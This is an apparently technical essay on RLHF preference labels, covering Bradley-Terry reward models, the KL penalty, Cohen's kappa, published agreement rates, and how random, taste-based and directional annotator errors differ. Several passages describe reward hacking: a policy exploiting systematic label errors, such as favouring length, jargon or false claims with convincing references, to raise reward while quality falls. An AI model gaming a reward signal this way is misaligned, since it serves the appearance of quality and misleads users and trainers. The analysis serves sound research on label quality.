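# Random disagreement and directional bias in preference labels: what inter-annotator agreement does and does not show

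## How preference labels train a model, and how agreement is measured

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains a language model on people's judgments of its responses. A person reads two responses to the same prompt and picks the better one. Developers use many thousands of these choices to train a second model to score responses, then train the language model to produce responses that score well.

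Two people who judge the same pair of responses choose the same one in roughly 60% to 80% of cases, where choosing at random would give 50%. Whether this much disagreement lets a model exploit the labels and collect reward for responses that are not good depends on how training uses the labels and on what an agreement figure measures.

### From a choice between two responses to a trained model

A preference label is a judgment of which of two responses is better, and the person who gives it is an annotator. The usual method for training a model on these labels comes from InstructGPT, OpenAI's forerunner of ChatGPT. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu et al., 2022) describes three steps. First, the researchers trained the language model GPT-3 to imitate example answers written by a team of about 40 contractors. Second, they asked annotators to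 rank between four and nine responses to each of some 33,000 prompts. A ranking of nine responses contains 36 pairs. They used these pairs to train a reward model, which takes a prompt and a response and returns a single number. Third, a reinforcement learning algorithm adjusted the language model, called the policy in this role, so that its responses received higher numbers from the reward model.

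In that last step, the policy writes a response, the reward model scores it, and the algorithm makes high-scoring responses more probable. The step uses no human labels, so an annotator's mistake can affect the policy only through what the reward model learned from it.

RLHF is now one of several stages in this training, according to Lambert's (2025) textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*. For mathematics and code, developers also train models with verifiers, programs that check whether a response is correct and reward it accordingly. Language models now supply many of the preference labels that people once gave, but Lambert reports that the leading laboratories still regard human preference data as a competitive advantage.

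The reward model has to produce scores, and annotators supply only choices. A formula from 1952, the Bradley-Terry model, connects the two. If responses A and B have scores r_A and r_B, then

P(A preferred to B) = sigmoid(r_A − r_B), where sigmoid(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)).

If A scores 2 and B scores 1, the difference is 1, and sigmoid(1) is about 0.73, so the model predicts that an annotator will choose A 73% of the time. Equal scores give 50%, and a difference of 3 gives 95%. Scores of 102 and 101 would also give 73%, because only the difference matters. Liu, Shi and Sun (2026) make this point in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a statistical survey with the same title as Lambert's book. Preference labels therefore cannot show that a response is good in absolute terms.

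Developers fit the reward model by maximum likelihood, which means adjusting its parameters to make the collected labels as probable as possible. Each comparison contributes a loss of −log sigmoid(r_chosen − r_rejected). In the example, a label for A adds 0.31 to the loss and a label for B adds 1.31. If 73 annotators out of 100 choose A and 27 choose B, the average loss is lowest when the score difference is almost exactly 1, where the predicted share choosing A equals the actual share. Without the 27 labels for B, the fit would keep increasing the difference.

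The formula therefore implies some disagreement. Two annotators who each independently choose A with probability 0.73 will agree only 61% of the time (0.73² + 0.27²). If the Bradley-Terry model were exactly right and the typical pair of responses were one point apart, the agreement rate would be near the bottom of the published range.

The remaining piece is a restraint on the policy. Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020), in *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, who trained models to summarise Reddit posts, gave the policy this reward for a response y to a prompt x:

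R(x, y) = r(x, y) − β log[π(y|x) / π₀(y|x)]

Here r is the reward model's score, π(y|x) is the probability that the policy produces the response, and π₀(y|x) is the probability that the starting model produces it. The average of the logarithm over the policy's own responses is the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence, a standard measure of how far one probability distribution has moved from another, so the term is called the KL penalty. The coefficient β sets its strength. With the value of 0.05 that Stiennon and colleagues used in their main runs, a response that has become 100 times as probable as it was at the start loses about 0.23 points. A gap of 0.23 corresponds to a 56–44 split among annotators under the Bradley-Terry formula. This penalty is small for so large a change, and the policy will change that much wherever doing so raises the reward model's score by slightly more than the penalty.

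Stiennon and colleagues say the penalty keeps the policy from collapsing onto a single kind of answer and keeps its responses close to those on which the reward model was trained. The second purpose matters more here because the reward model has had no chance to learn from comparisons of texts unlike those the annotators read. Liu and colleagues warn that without the penalty, the policy may drift away from its starting point and exploit the reward model's weaknesses. This can lead to overoptimization, in which the reward model's score keeps rising while quality falls. Quality here means the standard that the labels are supposed to track, such as correctness or real helpfulness, rather than whatever annotators happen to choose. The penalty limits how far the policy drifts but does not correct the reward.

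### Raw agreement and Cohen's kappa

The simplest statistic is the agreement rate, the share of comparisons on which two annotators choose the same response. Researchers usually measure it on a sample, because most comparisons get only one label. Stiennon and colleagues drew about 10–20% of each annotator's questions from a shared pool and measured agreement on comparisons that more than one person had labeled. When they checked annotators against researchers, they left out comparisons on which either person had expressed indifference. Leaving these out probably raises the agreement rate, since people disagree more often on close calls.

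Some agreement is due to chance. Artstein and Poesio, in *Inter-Coder Agreement for Computational Linguistics*, explain that chance agreement is more likely when there are fewer categories or when one category is much more common than the rest. Two annotators who pick at random between two responses agree half the time. If they can also choose "tie" and pick at random among all three options with equal probability, they agree a third of the time. So 65% agreement is a better result on a form with ties than on one without.

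Cohen's kappa is the usual correction:

kappa = (observed agreement − expected agreement) / (1 − expected agreement)

A chance-corrected agreement coefficient equals 1 when annotators agree perfectly, 0 when they agree as often as chance would predict, and less than 0 when they agree less often than that. In an invented example, two annotators each judge the same 200 pairs of responses.

| | Annotator 2 chooses first response | Annotator 2 chooses second response | Total |
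|---|---|---|---|
| Annotator 1 chooses first response | 73 | 27 | 100 |
| Annotator 1 chooses second response | 27 | 73 | 100 |
| Total | 100 | 100 | 200 |

The two annotators agree on 73 + 73 = 146 pairs, or 73%. Each annotator picks the first response half the time. If their picks were independent, both would pick the first response in 0.5 × 0.5 = 25% of cases and the second in another 25%, so the expected agreement is 50%. Kappa is then (0.73 − 0.50) / (1 − 0.50) = 0.46.

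The same steps work for any agreement rate a. If both annotators choose each of two options half the time, the expected agreement is ½, so kappa = (a − ½) / ½ = 2a − 1. An agreement rate of 60% gives a kappa of 0.20, and one of 80% gives 0.60. The formula also holds if only one annotator's choices are evenly split, because half of the other's choices are still expected to match by chance, whatever their proportions.

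Preference labels normally meet this condition, since which response appears first is arbitrary. *HelpSteer3-Preference* (Wang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) describes a dataset of about 40,000 comparisons from the chip company NVIDIA. Annotators graded each pair from −3 (the first response is much better) to 3 (the second is much better), and the average grade was −0.003. For data like these, kappa on the plain choice of winner only rescales the agreement rate, usually to a lower number, and adds no information.

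Both numbers also have sampling error. In *Counting on Consensus*, a guide to agreement statistics, James (2026) urges researchers to publish confidence intervals with them. Treating the 200 pairs above as independent gives 95% intervals of about 67% to 79% for raw agreement and 0.34 to 0.58 for kappa. With intervals this wide, a difference of a few points between two small studies could easily be due to chance.

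### When high agreement gives a kappa near zero

The simple relation between the two statistics does not hold when one answer is much more common than the others. *PairPref* (Lu, Wu and Zhang, 2026), a benchmark that tests when an AI assistant should act on a user's remembered tastes, is a recent example. Two annotators checked 400 test situations and judged, among other things, whether the user's request was natural and answerable, and they answered yes for nearly all of them.

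| | Annotator 2: yes | Annotator 2: no | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Annotator 1: yes | 391 | 6 | 397 |
| Annotator 1: no | 3 | 0 | 3 |
| Total | 394 | 6 | 400 |

The two annotators agreed on 391 of 400 situations, or 97.75%. But two people who say yes this often would agree on 97.77% by chance, so kappa was −0.010. On a different question about the same situations, where the benchmark's design made yes and no about equally common, they agreed 99.25% of the time and kappa was 0.985, as 2a − 1 predicts. Kappa was low on the first question because the annotators never both labelled the same request defective, which does not mean that they were careless, but the data provide no evidence that they could recognise a defective request.

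Di Eugenio and Glass (2004), in *The Kappa Statistic*, use two tables to isolate the effect of category frequency on kappa. In both, two annotators agree on 90 of 100 items. Kappa is 0.80 when the two categories are equally common, but −0.053 when one category makes up 95% of each annotator's labels (the paper prints −0.048, a small arithmetic error).

An analyst can get either of those values from the same preference labels, depending on how the verdicts are recorded. Suppose every comparison sets a new model's response against an old model's. Both annotators favour the new model in 90 cases out of 100 and disagree on the other ten, with each favouring the new model in five. Recording the verdicts as "new" or "old" gives the lopsided table, with a kappa of −0.053. Recording them as "first" or "second" on a screen that shuffles the order gives the balanced table, with a kappa of about 0.80.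 A published kappa is therefore hard to interpret without knowing what the categories were. Di Eugenio and Glass recommend printing 2a − 1 next to it so that readers can see the effect.

They also describe an odder property of kappa, which is that it can rise as annotators differ more in how often they use each category. In their example, 65% agreement gives a kappa of 0.27 when the two annotators use the categories in similar proportions, and 0.42 when one uses the first category for 75 items and the other for 40. Annotators who use the categories in different proportions would agree less often by chance, so the same raw agreement produces a higher kappa.

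### Graded preferences and larger groups

Many projects ask annotators how much better the winner is. Weighted kappa suits such scales because it counts a disagreement as larger the further apart the two grades lie. In the common quadratic form the cost is the square of the distance, and

weighted kappa = 1 − (average cost observed) / (average cost expected by chance).

Weighted kappa with squared weights penalizes a disagreement by the square of the distance between the two grades. On the HelpSteer3 scale, grades of −3 and 3 get a penalty of 36, while grades of −1 and 1 get a penalty of 4. Grades of 1 and 3 also get a penalty of 4, even though both annotators picked the same winner. Lambert notes that the most common practice is to discard the grade and train the reward model on the winner alone. Under that practice, grades of −1 and 1 produce conflicting training labels and grades of 1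 and 3 do not, but weighted kappa penalizes them equally.

This is one reason why the 0.890 that Wang and colleagues report for HelpSteer3 is not directly comparable with the 0.46 calculated above. Another is that they filtered the labels. They collected three to five for each comparison, kept the three that agreed best, and dropped the comparison if those three still differed by more than two points. The 0.890 therefore describes the finished dataset fairly but is a poor guide to how often two annotators agree when they first read a pair.

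Krippendorff's alpha is 1 minus the ratio of observed to expected disagreement. It extends the same idea to any number of annotators, to graded scales, and to data in which not every annotator labeled every item.

### Repeating each other and tracking quality

All these statistics compare labels with other labels, so their meaning depends on who produced the labels. Agreement between annotators compares people doing the same job. Agreement between annotators and researchers comes closer to testing whether the annotators are judging the right thing, because the researchers designed the task and know what the labels are for. Stiennon and colleagues measured both and found that researchers agreed with annotators about as often as with one another (77% and 73%, with overlapping margins). A researcher's label is a better proxy for quality than a second annotator's, but it is still imperfect, since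 researchers also disagree about which summary is better.

Reliability is the degree to which annotators agree with each other, and validity is the degree to which their labels track what they are meant to track, which for preference labels is quality. Artstein and Poesio stress that good agreement cannot guarantee validity, since two observers may share a prejudice and both be wrong. For example, two annotators who always choose the longer response will agree 100% of the time, with a kappa of 1, but their labels will track quality only as well as length does. Stiennon and colleagues describe a similar case from the project that preceded theirs, in which annotators preferred summaries that copied passages from the source text, and the trained model wrote summaries that annotators rated highly but researchers thought fairly poor.

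The traditional view also holds that reliability is necessary for validity, though not sufficient. Artstein and Poesio reason that if annotators contradict each other, either some of them are wrong or the scheme does not fit the data. James is more lenient and allows that low agreement may reflect real ambiguity in the items. The stricter view is sensible for a corpus whose labels will be relied on individually. But a reward model is trained on tens of thousands of labels together, so any single label can be wrong without much consequence as long as the errors do not accumulate in one direction.

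A policy can exploit errors in preference labels only if they add up to an error in the reward that depends on something the policy can produce, such as length, flattery or a confident tone. Training can then teach the policy to trigger that error. An agreement rate measures how often two people prefer the same response in a pair. What can we infer from a low rate about exploitable errors?

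## Agreement rates reported for preference datasets

How low the rates are depends on who was compared with whom and how researchers counted agreement. In *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (2019), Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues at OpenAI asked annotators to pick the best of four texts. The texts were either continuations of a book passage, from which annotators chose the happiest, or summaries of a Reddit post. A year later, Stiennon and colleagues had annotators compare Reddit summaries in pairs instead of sets of four. In *WebGPT* (2021), Nakano, Hilton and colleagues had annotators compare long answers that a model wrote after searching the web.

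Most figures from outside OpenAI are lower. In Anthropic's *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Bai, Jones and colleagues, 2022), annotators chatted with a model and chose between two replies at each turn. Researchers and annotators agreed about 63% of the time on a sample of about 320 of these choices. In Wu (2026), participants matched existing helpful-and-harmless labels 56.1% of the time. *AlpacaFarm* (Dubois, Li and colleagues, 2023) measured how often one person agrees with the majority of three others, as a human benchmark for its simulated annotators. *Safe RLHF* (Dai, Pan and colleagues, 2023), from Peking University, compared agreement on a single overall question with agreement on separate questions about helpfulness and safety.

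| Source | Who agreed, and how often | Options and ties | Selection of annotators |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ziegler and colleagues, happy continuations | Author and annotator 44%; two annotators 38%; two authors 62% | Best of four | Contractor removed those who failed benchmark questions |
| Ziegler and colleagues, Reddit summaries | Author and annotator 38%; two annotators 46%; two authors 61% | Best of four | Same |
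| Stiennon and colleagues | Researcher and annotator 77%; two researchers 73%; two annotators 72% | Two; researcher comparisons leave out indifference | Minimum agreement with researchers; weakest dismissed |
| Nakano and colleagues | Researcher and annotator 74%; two annotators 73% | Two; a tie against a choice counts as half | Paid trial, checked by hand |
| Ouyang and colleagues | Two training annotators 72.6%; two held-out annotators 77.3% | Ranking of four to nine | Screening test for training annotators only |
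| Bai and colleagues | Researcher and annotator about 63% | Two; dataset leaves out ties and the weakest preferences | By quality of writing, not by agreement |
| Dubois and colleagues | One annotator and the majority of three 66% | Two, no ties | Kept 16 of 34 candidates, those above 70% agreement with the authors |
| Dai and colleagues | Annotators on one overall question 61.65%; on helpfulness 69.00%; on safety 66.53% | Two | Researchers inspected 10% of labels |

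The main text of the 2019 paper gives 38% and 46% as the agreement rates between authors and annotators, but its appendix lists them as the rates between annotators. The table here follows the appendix, which gives a more detailed breakdown.

### Putting the rates on one scale

Some of the spread in the table comes from differences in how agreement is calculated. Suppose two annotators judge 100 pairs and may call a tie. Both choose a winner on 70 pairs, and they choose the same one on 56 of those. One chooses a winner and the other calls a tie on 20 pairs. Both call a tie on the other 10.

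Suppose two people each compare the same 100 pairs. They make the same choice on 56 and opposite choices on 14, both call a tie on 10, and only one of them calls a tie on the other 20. If researchers drop every pair with a tie, as Stiennon and colleagues did when checking annotators against researchers, the agreement rate is 56 out of 70, or 80%. Nakano and colleagues gave half credit when only one person was neutral, which gives 76% if two ties get full credit. If the form doesn't offer a tie and people guess when they have no preference, the expected rate is 71%. If a tie is a third answer that has to match exactly, the rate is 66%. The same opinions can therefore produce rates from 66% to 80%, depending on how ties are handled.

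Bai and colleagues excluded ties and the weakest preferences, which should have raised their agreement rate, but it is still one of the lowest in the table. They suspected that the 320 comparisons were an unrepresentative sample, because their reward model was also several points less accurate on them than on the full test set. Sampling error alone gives a 95% interval of about 58% to 68%.

The four-way figures are much lower than the others partly because random choice among four options produces only 25% agreement, compared with 50% for pairs. Correcting for chance allows a rough conversion. The authors' 61% agreement on Reddit summaries becomes (0.61 − 0.25) / 0.75 = 0.48, equivalent to 74% agreement on pairs. The 38% agreement between authors and annotators becomes 0.17, equivalent to about 59% on pairs.

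The 66% from Dubois and colleagues should be adjusted in the other direction, because the majority of three people is more consistent than one person. Suppose that on every pair of responses, each annotator independently picks the more popular one with probability 0.74. A majority of three then picks it 83% of the time, and a fourth annotator agrees with that majority on 66% of pairs, but two individual annotators agree on only 62%. The gap disappears if annotators are either unanimous or evenly split on every pair, so the rate between two individuals is probably between 62% and 66%.

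### Difficulty

Researchers in the Reddit project agreed with each other on about 65% of the hardest comparisons and about 80% of the easiest. The hardest comparisons were between two summaries from the same trained policy, while the easiest were between a summary from an earlier model and one written by the post's author. The people and the task were the same, so the 15-point gap comes from the choice of pairs. Under the Bradley-Terry formula, agreement rates of 65% and 80% correspond to score differences of about 1.2 and 2.1.

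Stiennon and colleagues print one hard case in full. A bride-to-be writes that she is anxious about shopping for a wedding dress without her mother and worries that she will cry and offend her future mother-in-law. One summary covers her worries about the dress and the bridal party but wrongly says she doubts whether to try on dresses. The other is accurate but mentions only the fear of crying in front of the mother-in-law. Four annotators chose the first summary and three chose the second. Nine of the 21 pairs of annotators therefore agree, or 43%, which is the lowest rate possible when seven people choose between two summaries. This split could have arisen without any carelessness, because the instructions asked for both coverage and accuracy but gave no fixed rule for trading one against the other.

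Agreement may also fall as models improve. Bai and colleagues found that their reward model was less accurate on comparisons in which both replies scored above a threshold, and that its accuracy fell further as they raised the threshold. They suggest that good replies are harder to tell apart, that two good replies tend to have similar scores, and that their data contained few good replies. The first two reasons also apply to people. Agreement could therefore decline in a project that collects new labels on each improved policy, even if its annotators judge as carefully as before.

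The highest agreement rate from the Reddit project is 95%, for comparisons that the researchers had discussed with each other. Some disagreement is probably oversight that a second look would correct, but this figure doesn't show that most of it is. Two people who have discussed a comparison are no longer judging it independently, and one may have given way to the other.

Dai and colleagues report a similar gap. Their annotators agreed with each other on 69.00% of helpfulness questions and 66.53% of safety questions, yet researchers who inspected a tenth of the labels approved at least 90% of them. The researchers had presumably seen each label, so they only had to find it defensible, and on a close call either answer is defensible. Approval rates and agreement rates after discussion are therefore not comparable to agreement rates between people who judged separately.

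### Instructions and the choice of annotators

The two OpenAI projects on Reddit summaries offer the best evidence that training and supervision raise agreement. In 2019, annotators had a few lines of instructions and about 100 examples, and they had to answer quickly. On the two-option scale, the researchers agreed with them about 59% of the time. In 2020, new annotators labeled a practice set, and for some of the items they immediately saw which summary the researchers had chosen and why. They could ask questions in a shared chat room, and the researchers dismissed those who performed worst. Researchers and annotators then agreed 77% of the time.

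Over the same period, agreement between researchers barely changed, from the equivalent of 74% to 73%. If the later comparisons had been easier, that figure should have risen too. The exact size of the improvement is uncertain, because the language models also changed between the projects and the conversion from four options is rough. The annotators learned to choose as the researchers would, which improved quality to the extent that the researchers were right.

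Asking annotators about each quality separately can also raise agreement. Dai and colleagues collected labels in two ways on responses from their first round of training. When annotators gave one overall preference, they agreed on 61.65% of comparisons. When they ranked helpfulness and harmlessness separately, agreement was about seven points higher for helpfulness and five points higher for harmlessness. The researchers' approval rate was at least 90% with separate rankings, compared with less than 80% with a single preference.

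When a user asks for help with a crime, one response may answer fully while another refuses. Two annotators may agree that the first is more helpful and the second safer, but still choose different winners because they weigh the two qualities differently. Asking about helpfulness and safety separately removes that source of disagreement from the labels, but someone still has to decide how much helpfulness to give up for safety. In Safe RLHF, the developers decide this when they set a limit on harm during training.

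Nakano and colleagues narrowed the question in a different way. Their annotators marked whether each claim had support from a reliable reference or was common knowledge, rather than whether it was true, then compared the two answers for overall usefulness. A comparison took about ten minutes. The researchers chose this procedure because independent fact-checking would have been difficult and subjective. It probably made the labels more consistent, but they are a weaker measure of truth because a false claim with a convincing reference can pass.

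Bai and colleagues instead let annotators decide what "helpful" and "harmful" meant. They selected people who wrote well, expecting them to be good judges too, and hoped that variety would make up for less checking. Agreement of 63% is roughly what one would expect from that approach, although chatbot conversations also differ from Reddit summaries in many ways that could affect agreement.

Screening has less predictable effects than training. Ouyang and colleagues selected their training annotators partly for agreement with researchers on rankings, with a soft cutoff of 75%. The held-out annotators came from the same suppliers and took no screening test, but they agreed with each other more often (77.3 ± 1.3%) than the training annotators did (72.6 ± 1.5%). The difference is unlikely to be due to chance. Agreement was only one of the screening criteria, which also included recognising offensive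 content affecting different groups and writing careful responses to sensitive prompts. A person can also agree well with researchers during screening without agreeing especially well with other annotators later.

Short tests also let many people through by luck. Dubois and colleagues used 25 questions and kept everyone who matched the authors on more than 70% of them (at least 18). Someone whose true agreement rate is 60% has about a 15% chance of passing. The 70% cutoff describes only scores on the test, and the people who passed will probably match the authors somewhat less often afterwards.

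### HelpSteer2 before and after filtering

Researchers can also raise agreement by discarding some labels after collecting them. The effect is hard for outsiders to see because many projects publish only one combined label per comparison. In *Diverging Preferences*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025) released the individual labels for two datasets, MultiPref and NVIDIA's HelpSteer2. The weighted kappas they report are far below those NVIDIA published for its finished preference datasets.

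| Dataset | Weighted kappa | What annotators gave | Labels included |
|---|---|---|---|
| MultiPref | 0.268 | A choice or a tie, and whether the winner was slightly or significantly better | All four per comparison |
| HelpSteer2, individual scores | 0.389 | A score from 1 to 5 for each response | All three to five per comparison |
| HelpSteer2, released preferences | 0.878 | A direct comparison | The three closest; large disagreements dropped |
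| HelpSteer3-Preference | 0.890 | A direct comparison from −3 to 3 | The three closest; large disagreements dropped |

Filtering, rather than a difference between annotators, probably explains much of the gap between kappas of 0.389 and 0.878 for what is nominally the same dataset. As an extreme case, suppose annotators choose between two responses by flipping a coin, and the researchers keep the three labels that agree best. With three annotators, there is nothing to discard, and the agreement rate is 50%. With four, it rises to 75%. With five, at least three labels must be the same, so the agreement rate is 100% and kappa is 1, although the labels contain no information. On a graded scale, this selection also raises agreement, but less drastically. Dropping the comparisons on which even the closest three labels disagree raises it further.

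The two HelpSteer2 figures differ in more than filtering. For the 0.389 figure, Zhang and colleagues calculated each annotator's preference by subtracting one response's score from the other's. An annotator who gives both responses a 4 then counts as having no preference, even if they would have chosen one when asked directly. Subtraction also combines the errors in the two scores, so if those errors are independent and have equal variance, the difference has twice the error variance of a single score. One advantage of subtraction is that it cancels out generosity, so an annotator who scores everything a point too high still gets the difference right.

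The released preferences avoid these problems because annotators compared the responses directly. The two kappas also cover different sets of comparisons. The public release of HelpSteer2 contained about 10,000 pairs, and adding back those with high disagreement brought the total to about 12,000. Separating the effect of filtering from the effect of the question would require the kappa for the direct comparisons before any were removed.

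Zhang and colleagues also counted the comparisons on which annotators favoured different responses, leaving out those where every label was a tie or a slight preference. These comparisons made up 39% of MultiPref and 24% of HelpSteer2. Zhang and colleagues attributed most of the disagreement to taste and vague prompts rather than mistakes. These percentages rise with the number of annotators per comparison, so subtracting them from 100% does not give the rate at which two annotators agree. If any two people agree on 72% of comparisons and all comparisons are equally difficult, four people will be unanimous on 48%.

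Filtering that improves kappa does not necessarily improve the data. Stiennon and colleagues found that excluding labels given with low confidence made their reward model worse. Excluding the annotators who agreed least with others did not help either, because their labels were noisier than average but still contained some information the reward model could use. These results come from one project with closely supervised annotators, and they may not hold where some people answer at random.

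### What the rates support

The figures show that preference labels contain a real signal, because annotators in every project in the table agreed more often than chance, including in projects with little training and no filter for agreement. The figures do not support ranking the datasets, because a ten-point gap between two projects could come from the treatment of ties, the difficulty of the pairs or the selection of annotators, and usually all three differ. Comparisons within a project, such as the one between single and separate questions in Safe RLHF, are more informative because fewer things change at once.

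An agreement rate only loosely limits how well any model can predict a single annotator's choice. Suppose each label behind the 72.6% agreement rate from Ouyang and colleagues is an independent draw from the same pool of annotators. Annotators could split 84–16 on every comparison, in which case a perfect model of the group would predict individual labels correctly 84% of the time. They could also be unanimous on 45% of comparisons and evenly split on the rest, which would give the same agreement rate but a best possible accuracy of 73%. The reward models in that project predicted the labels of the annotators they had learned from with 72.4% accuracy, which could be nearly the best possible or more than ten points below it.

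Even when annotators have a low agreement rate with researchers, a reward model trained on the annotators' labels can be closer to the researchers' judgment than the annotators are. The largest reward model that Bai and colleagues trained agreed with the researchers slightly more often than the annotators did, probably because errors in individual labels partly cancelled out.

None of the published rates measures whether the annotators' errors are biased in one direction. In the Anthropic sample, researcher and annotator disagreed on about 118 of 320 comparisons. The agreement rate would be 63% whether the annotators had picked the longer reply in half of those 118 or in all of them, but only the second pattern would lead a reward model to overvalue length.

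## Three kinds of error behind one agreement rate

The words "noise" and "bias" are too vague to distinguish errors that favour longer replies from errors unrelated to length, partly because one set of labels can contain both.

Random disagreement is label error that does not depend on the features of the responses, given which response is better. An annotator who errs at random on 20% of pairs picks the worse response 20% of the time, whether it is the longer or the shorter one. The error rate also stays the same across differences in tone, formatting and every other feature.

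Taste-based disagreement comes from stable differences between annotators, such as a preference for long or short answers, so knowing who gave a label helps to predict it. *Consistency is Key* (2023) proposes asking the same people to label the same items again. Annotators who repeat their own choices but differ from each other probably have different tastes. If they also contradict themselves, the items are probably ambiguous or difficult.

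Annotators have a directional bias when, on average, they choose responses with some feature more often than the quality of those responses warrants. Suppose the longer response is better in half of all pairs. Annotators wrongly pick the longer response on 30% of the pairs where the shorter is better, but wrongly pick the shorter on only 10% of the pairs where the longer is better. They are wrong 20% of the time overall, like the annotator who errs at random, but the longer response now wins 60% of comparisons instead of 50%. Two annotators with this bias agree on 70% of pairs if their errors are otherwise independent, slightly more than the 68% for two who err at random on 20% of pairs.

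Directional bias can come from annotators' tastes, if more of them lean one way than the other. It can also exist without any disagreement, for example when every annotator always picks the longer response.

Krippendorff (2008), in *Systematic and Random Disagreement and the Reliability of Nominal Data*, separates systematic disagreement, which follows regular differences in how people label, from random disagreement, which follows no such pattern. Most reliability statistics combine the two, so he proposes a measure of each to accompany his alpha coefficient. Disagreement based on taste is systematic in this sense. The distinction doesn't cover a bias that all annotators share, because such a bias produces no disagreement.

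In *Noise*, written with the psychologist Daniel Kahneman, Sibony and Sunstein distinguish bias from noise by whether people share an error. Five shooters have a bias if their shots cluster below and to the left of the bullseye, and are noisy if their shots scatter around it. Sibony and Sunstein say that bias and noise contribute to overall error in exactly the same way, which is true of a single judgment. Its expected squared error is bias² + noise², as *Precision in the Face of Noise* explains for radiation oncologists. But a reward model learns from many labels, and averaging n independent judgments reduces the expected squared error to bias² + noise²/n. With a bias of 1 and noise of 2, it falls from 5 for a single judgment to 1.04 for an average of 100, and nearly all of the remaining error comes from bias.

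Errors can be independent and still fail to cancel. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk (2026), in *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data*, consider annotators whose preferences shift under stress. If the shifts are independent and average zero, they cancel out over many labels. But if stress makes most people favour, for example, warm and validating replies, averaging does not remove that bias, even when annotators become stressed independently. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk offer this as a hypothesis to test and do not show that it happens.

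### From error rates to an agreement rate

Suppose each of two annotators picks the worse response on a share e of pairs, independently of the other. They agree when both are right, which happens with probability (1 − e)², and when both are wrong, which happens with probability e². Two wrong annotators always agree because a pair has only one worse response. The agreement rate is therefore

a = (1 − e)² + e².

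An error rate of 10% gives 82% agreement, and one of 25% gives 62.5%. Solving for the error rate gives e = (1 − √(2a − 1)) / 2, where a is the agreement rate. If all disagreement came from independent errors of this kind, agreement rates of 60% and 80% would mean that annotators were wrong on about 28% and 11% of pairs, respectively.

When the two annotators have different error rates, e1 and e2, the formula becomes

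a = (1 − e1)(1 − e2) + e1e2.

If the first annotator is never wrong, the agreement rate is 1 − e2, which is the second annotator's accuracy. If the first annotator guesses at random, the agreement rate is 50% however accurate the second one is.

With three annotators, you can work out each person's error rate without knowing any correct answers. Platanios, Blum and Mitchell derive the solution for classifiers (programs that sort items into categories) in *Estimating Accuracy from Unlabeled Data*, and it applies equally to people. If annotators 1 and 2 agree on 74% of pairs, 1 and 3 on 66%, and 2 and 3 on 62%, their error rates must be 10%, 20% and 30%.

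Error rates can be estimated from agreement rates only if the errors are independent and each annotator is right more often than not. Replacing every error rate e with 1 − e leaves all the agreement rates unchanged, so 73% agreement fits both annotators who are wrong on 16.1% of pairs and annotators who are wrong on 83.9%. Assuming that annotators are right more than half the time is reasonable for preference labels as a whole, but less safe for some kinds of pair, such as those in which a false answer is more persuasive than a true one.

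Independence is the more doubtful assumption. Without it, the formula is

a = 1 − e1 − e2 + 2e12,

where e12 is the share of pairs on which both annotators are wrong. Two annotators who are each wrong on 30% of pairs agree 58% of the time if their errors are independent. They agree 100% of the time if they are wrong on the same pairs, and 40% if they are never wrong together. The same accuracy can therefore produce any agreement rate from 40% to 100%.

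Platanios and colleagues measured how far the errors of four classifiers departed from independence. The classifiers judged whether a phrase named, for example, a river or a fruit. Each relied on different evidence, such as spelling or nearby verbs, and the system's developers had tried to make their errors independent. Two classifiers were still wrong together roughly nine times as often as independence would imply. This result is about classifiers, but annotators read the same two responses under the same instructions, so it would be surprising if their errors were independent.

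### Five datasets, four with 73% agreement

OpenAI reported agreement rates near 73% for several groups of annotators in its projects. The table describes four invented datasets with that rate, and a fifth in which annotators always agree. In each pair, one response is better, and the last column shows how often a majority vote of very many annotators would pick the worse one.

| Dataset | How annotators choose | Agreement rate | Wrong labels | Wrong votes |
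|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random errors | Each errs at random on 16.1% of pairs | 73% | 16.1% | 0% |
| Coin flips | All are right on 46% of pairs; each guesses on the other 54% | 73% | 27% | 27% |
| Length tastes | 83.9% of annotators always pick the longer response, 16.1% the shorter; length is unrelated to quality | 73% | 50% | 50% |
| Shared errors | All are wrong on 20% of pairs; each errs at random on 21.5% of the others | 73% | 37.2% | 20% |
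| Unanimous | All are wrong on 20% of pairs and right on the others | 100% | 20% | 20% |

When errors are random, a majority vote among a few annotators usually gives the right answer. The majority is wrong on 6.9% of pairs with three annotators and on 3.2% with five. A policy trained on these labels can score higher only by writing better responses, because the errors don't favour any other feature.

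The coin-flip dataset follows a model from Beigman Klebanov and Beigman's *From Annotator Agreement to Noise Models*, in which annotators always agree on easy items and guess on hard ones. In this dataset, 46% of items are easy, so two annotators agree on 46% + 54%/2 = 73% of pairs. Kappa is 0.46, which in this model equals the share of easy items. Guessing is a crude description of how people handle hard items, but it has some support. In a metaphor project, Beigman Klebanov and Beigman found that annotators withdrew some of their own markings when asked about them again four to eight weeks later.

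When annotators can't tell which of two responses is better, a vote among them is as random as a single label. If the two responses are equally good, none of these labels is wrong and a policy has nothing to exploit. If one is better and annotators can't see it, the effect on a policy depends on what makes the pair hard. Beigman Klebanov and Beigman expect hard items to cluster around certain features. Suppose technical jargon makes a response impossible to judge. A bad answer full of jargon then wins half of the comparisons it would lose in plain language, so using jargon helps a policy that can't find a good answer and hurts one that has a good answer.

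Suppose annotators judge only by length, with 83.9% preferring the longer response and 16.1% the shorter. Two annotators then agree with probability 0.839² + 0.161² = 0.73. A majority vote picks the longer response every time, so a policy can raise its score by writing more. Under the Bradley-Terry formula, an 84–16 split gives the longer response an advantage of 1.65 points, about seven times the penalty in Stiennon and colleagues' main setting for a response that has become 100 times as probable.

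In this dataset, higher agreement would mean a larger exploitable error. If half of the annotators preferred long answers and half preferred short ones, they would agree on only 50% of pairs, but long answers would have no advantage on average. If all of them preferred long answers, they would agree on every pair, and long answers would have the largest possible advantage.

With shared errors, every annotator mislabels the same 20% of pairs. They agree on all of those pairs and on 66.25% of the rest, which gives 0.20 + 0.80 × 0.6625 = 0.73. A majority vote removes the random errors but leaves the shared ones. A policy can exploit the shared errors only if the mislabeled pairs have something in common that a reward model can detect. For example, if the worse response always contained a false claim with a convincing reference, which the WebGPT labeling procedure could let through, a policy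 would earn more reward by writing such claims.

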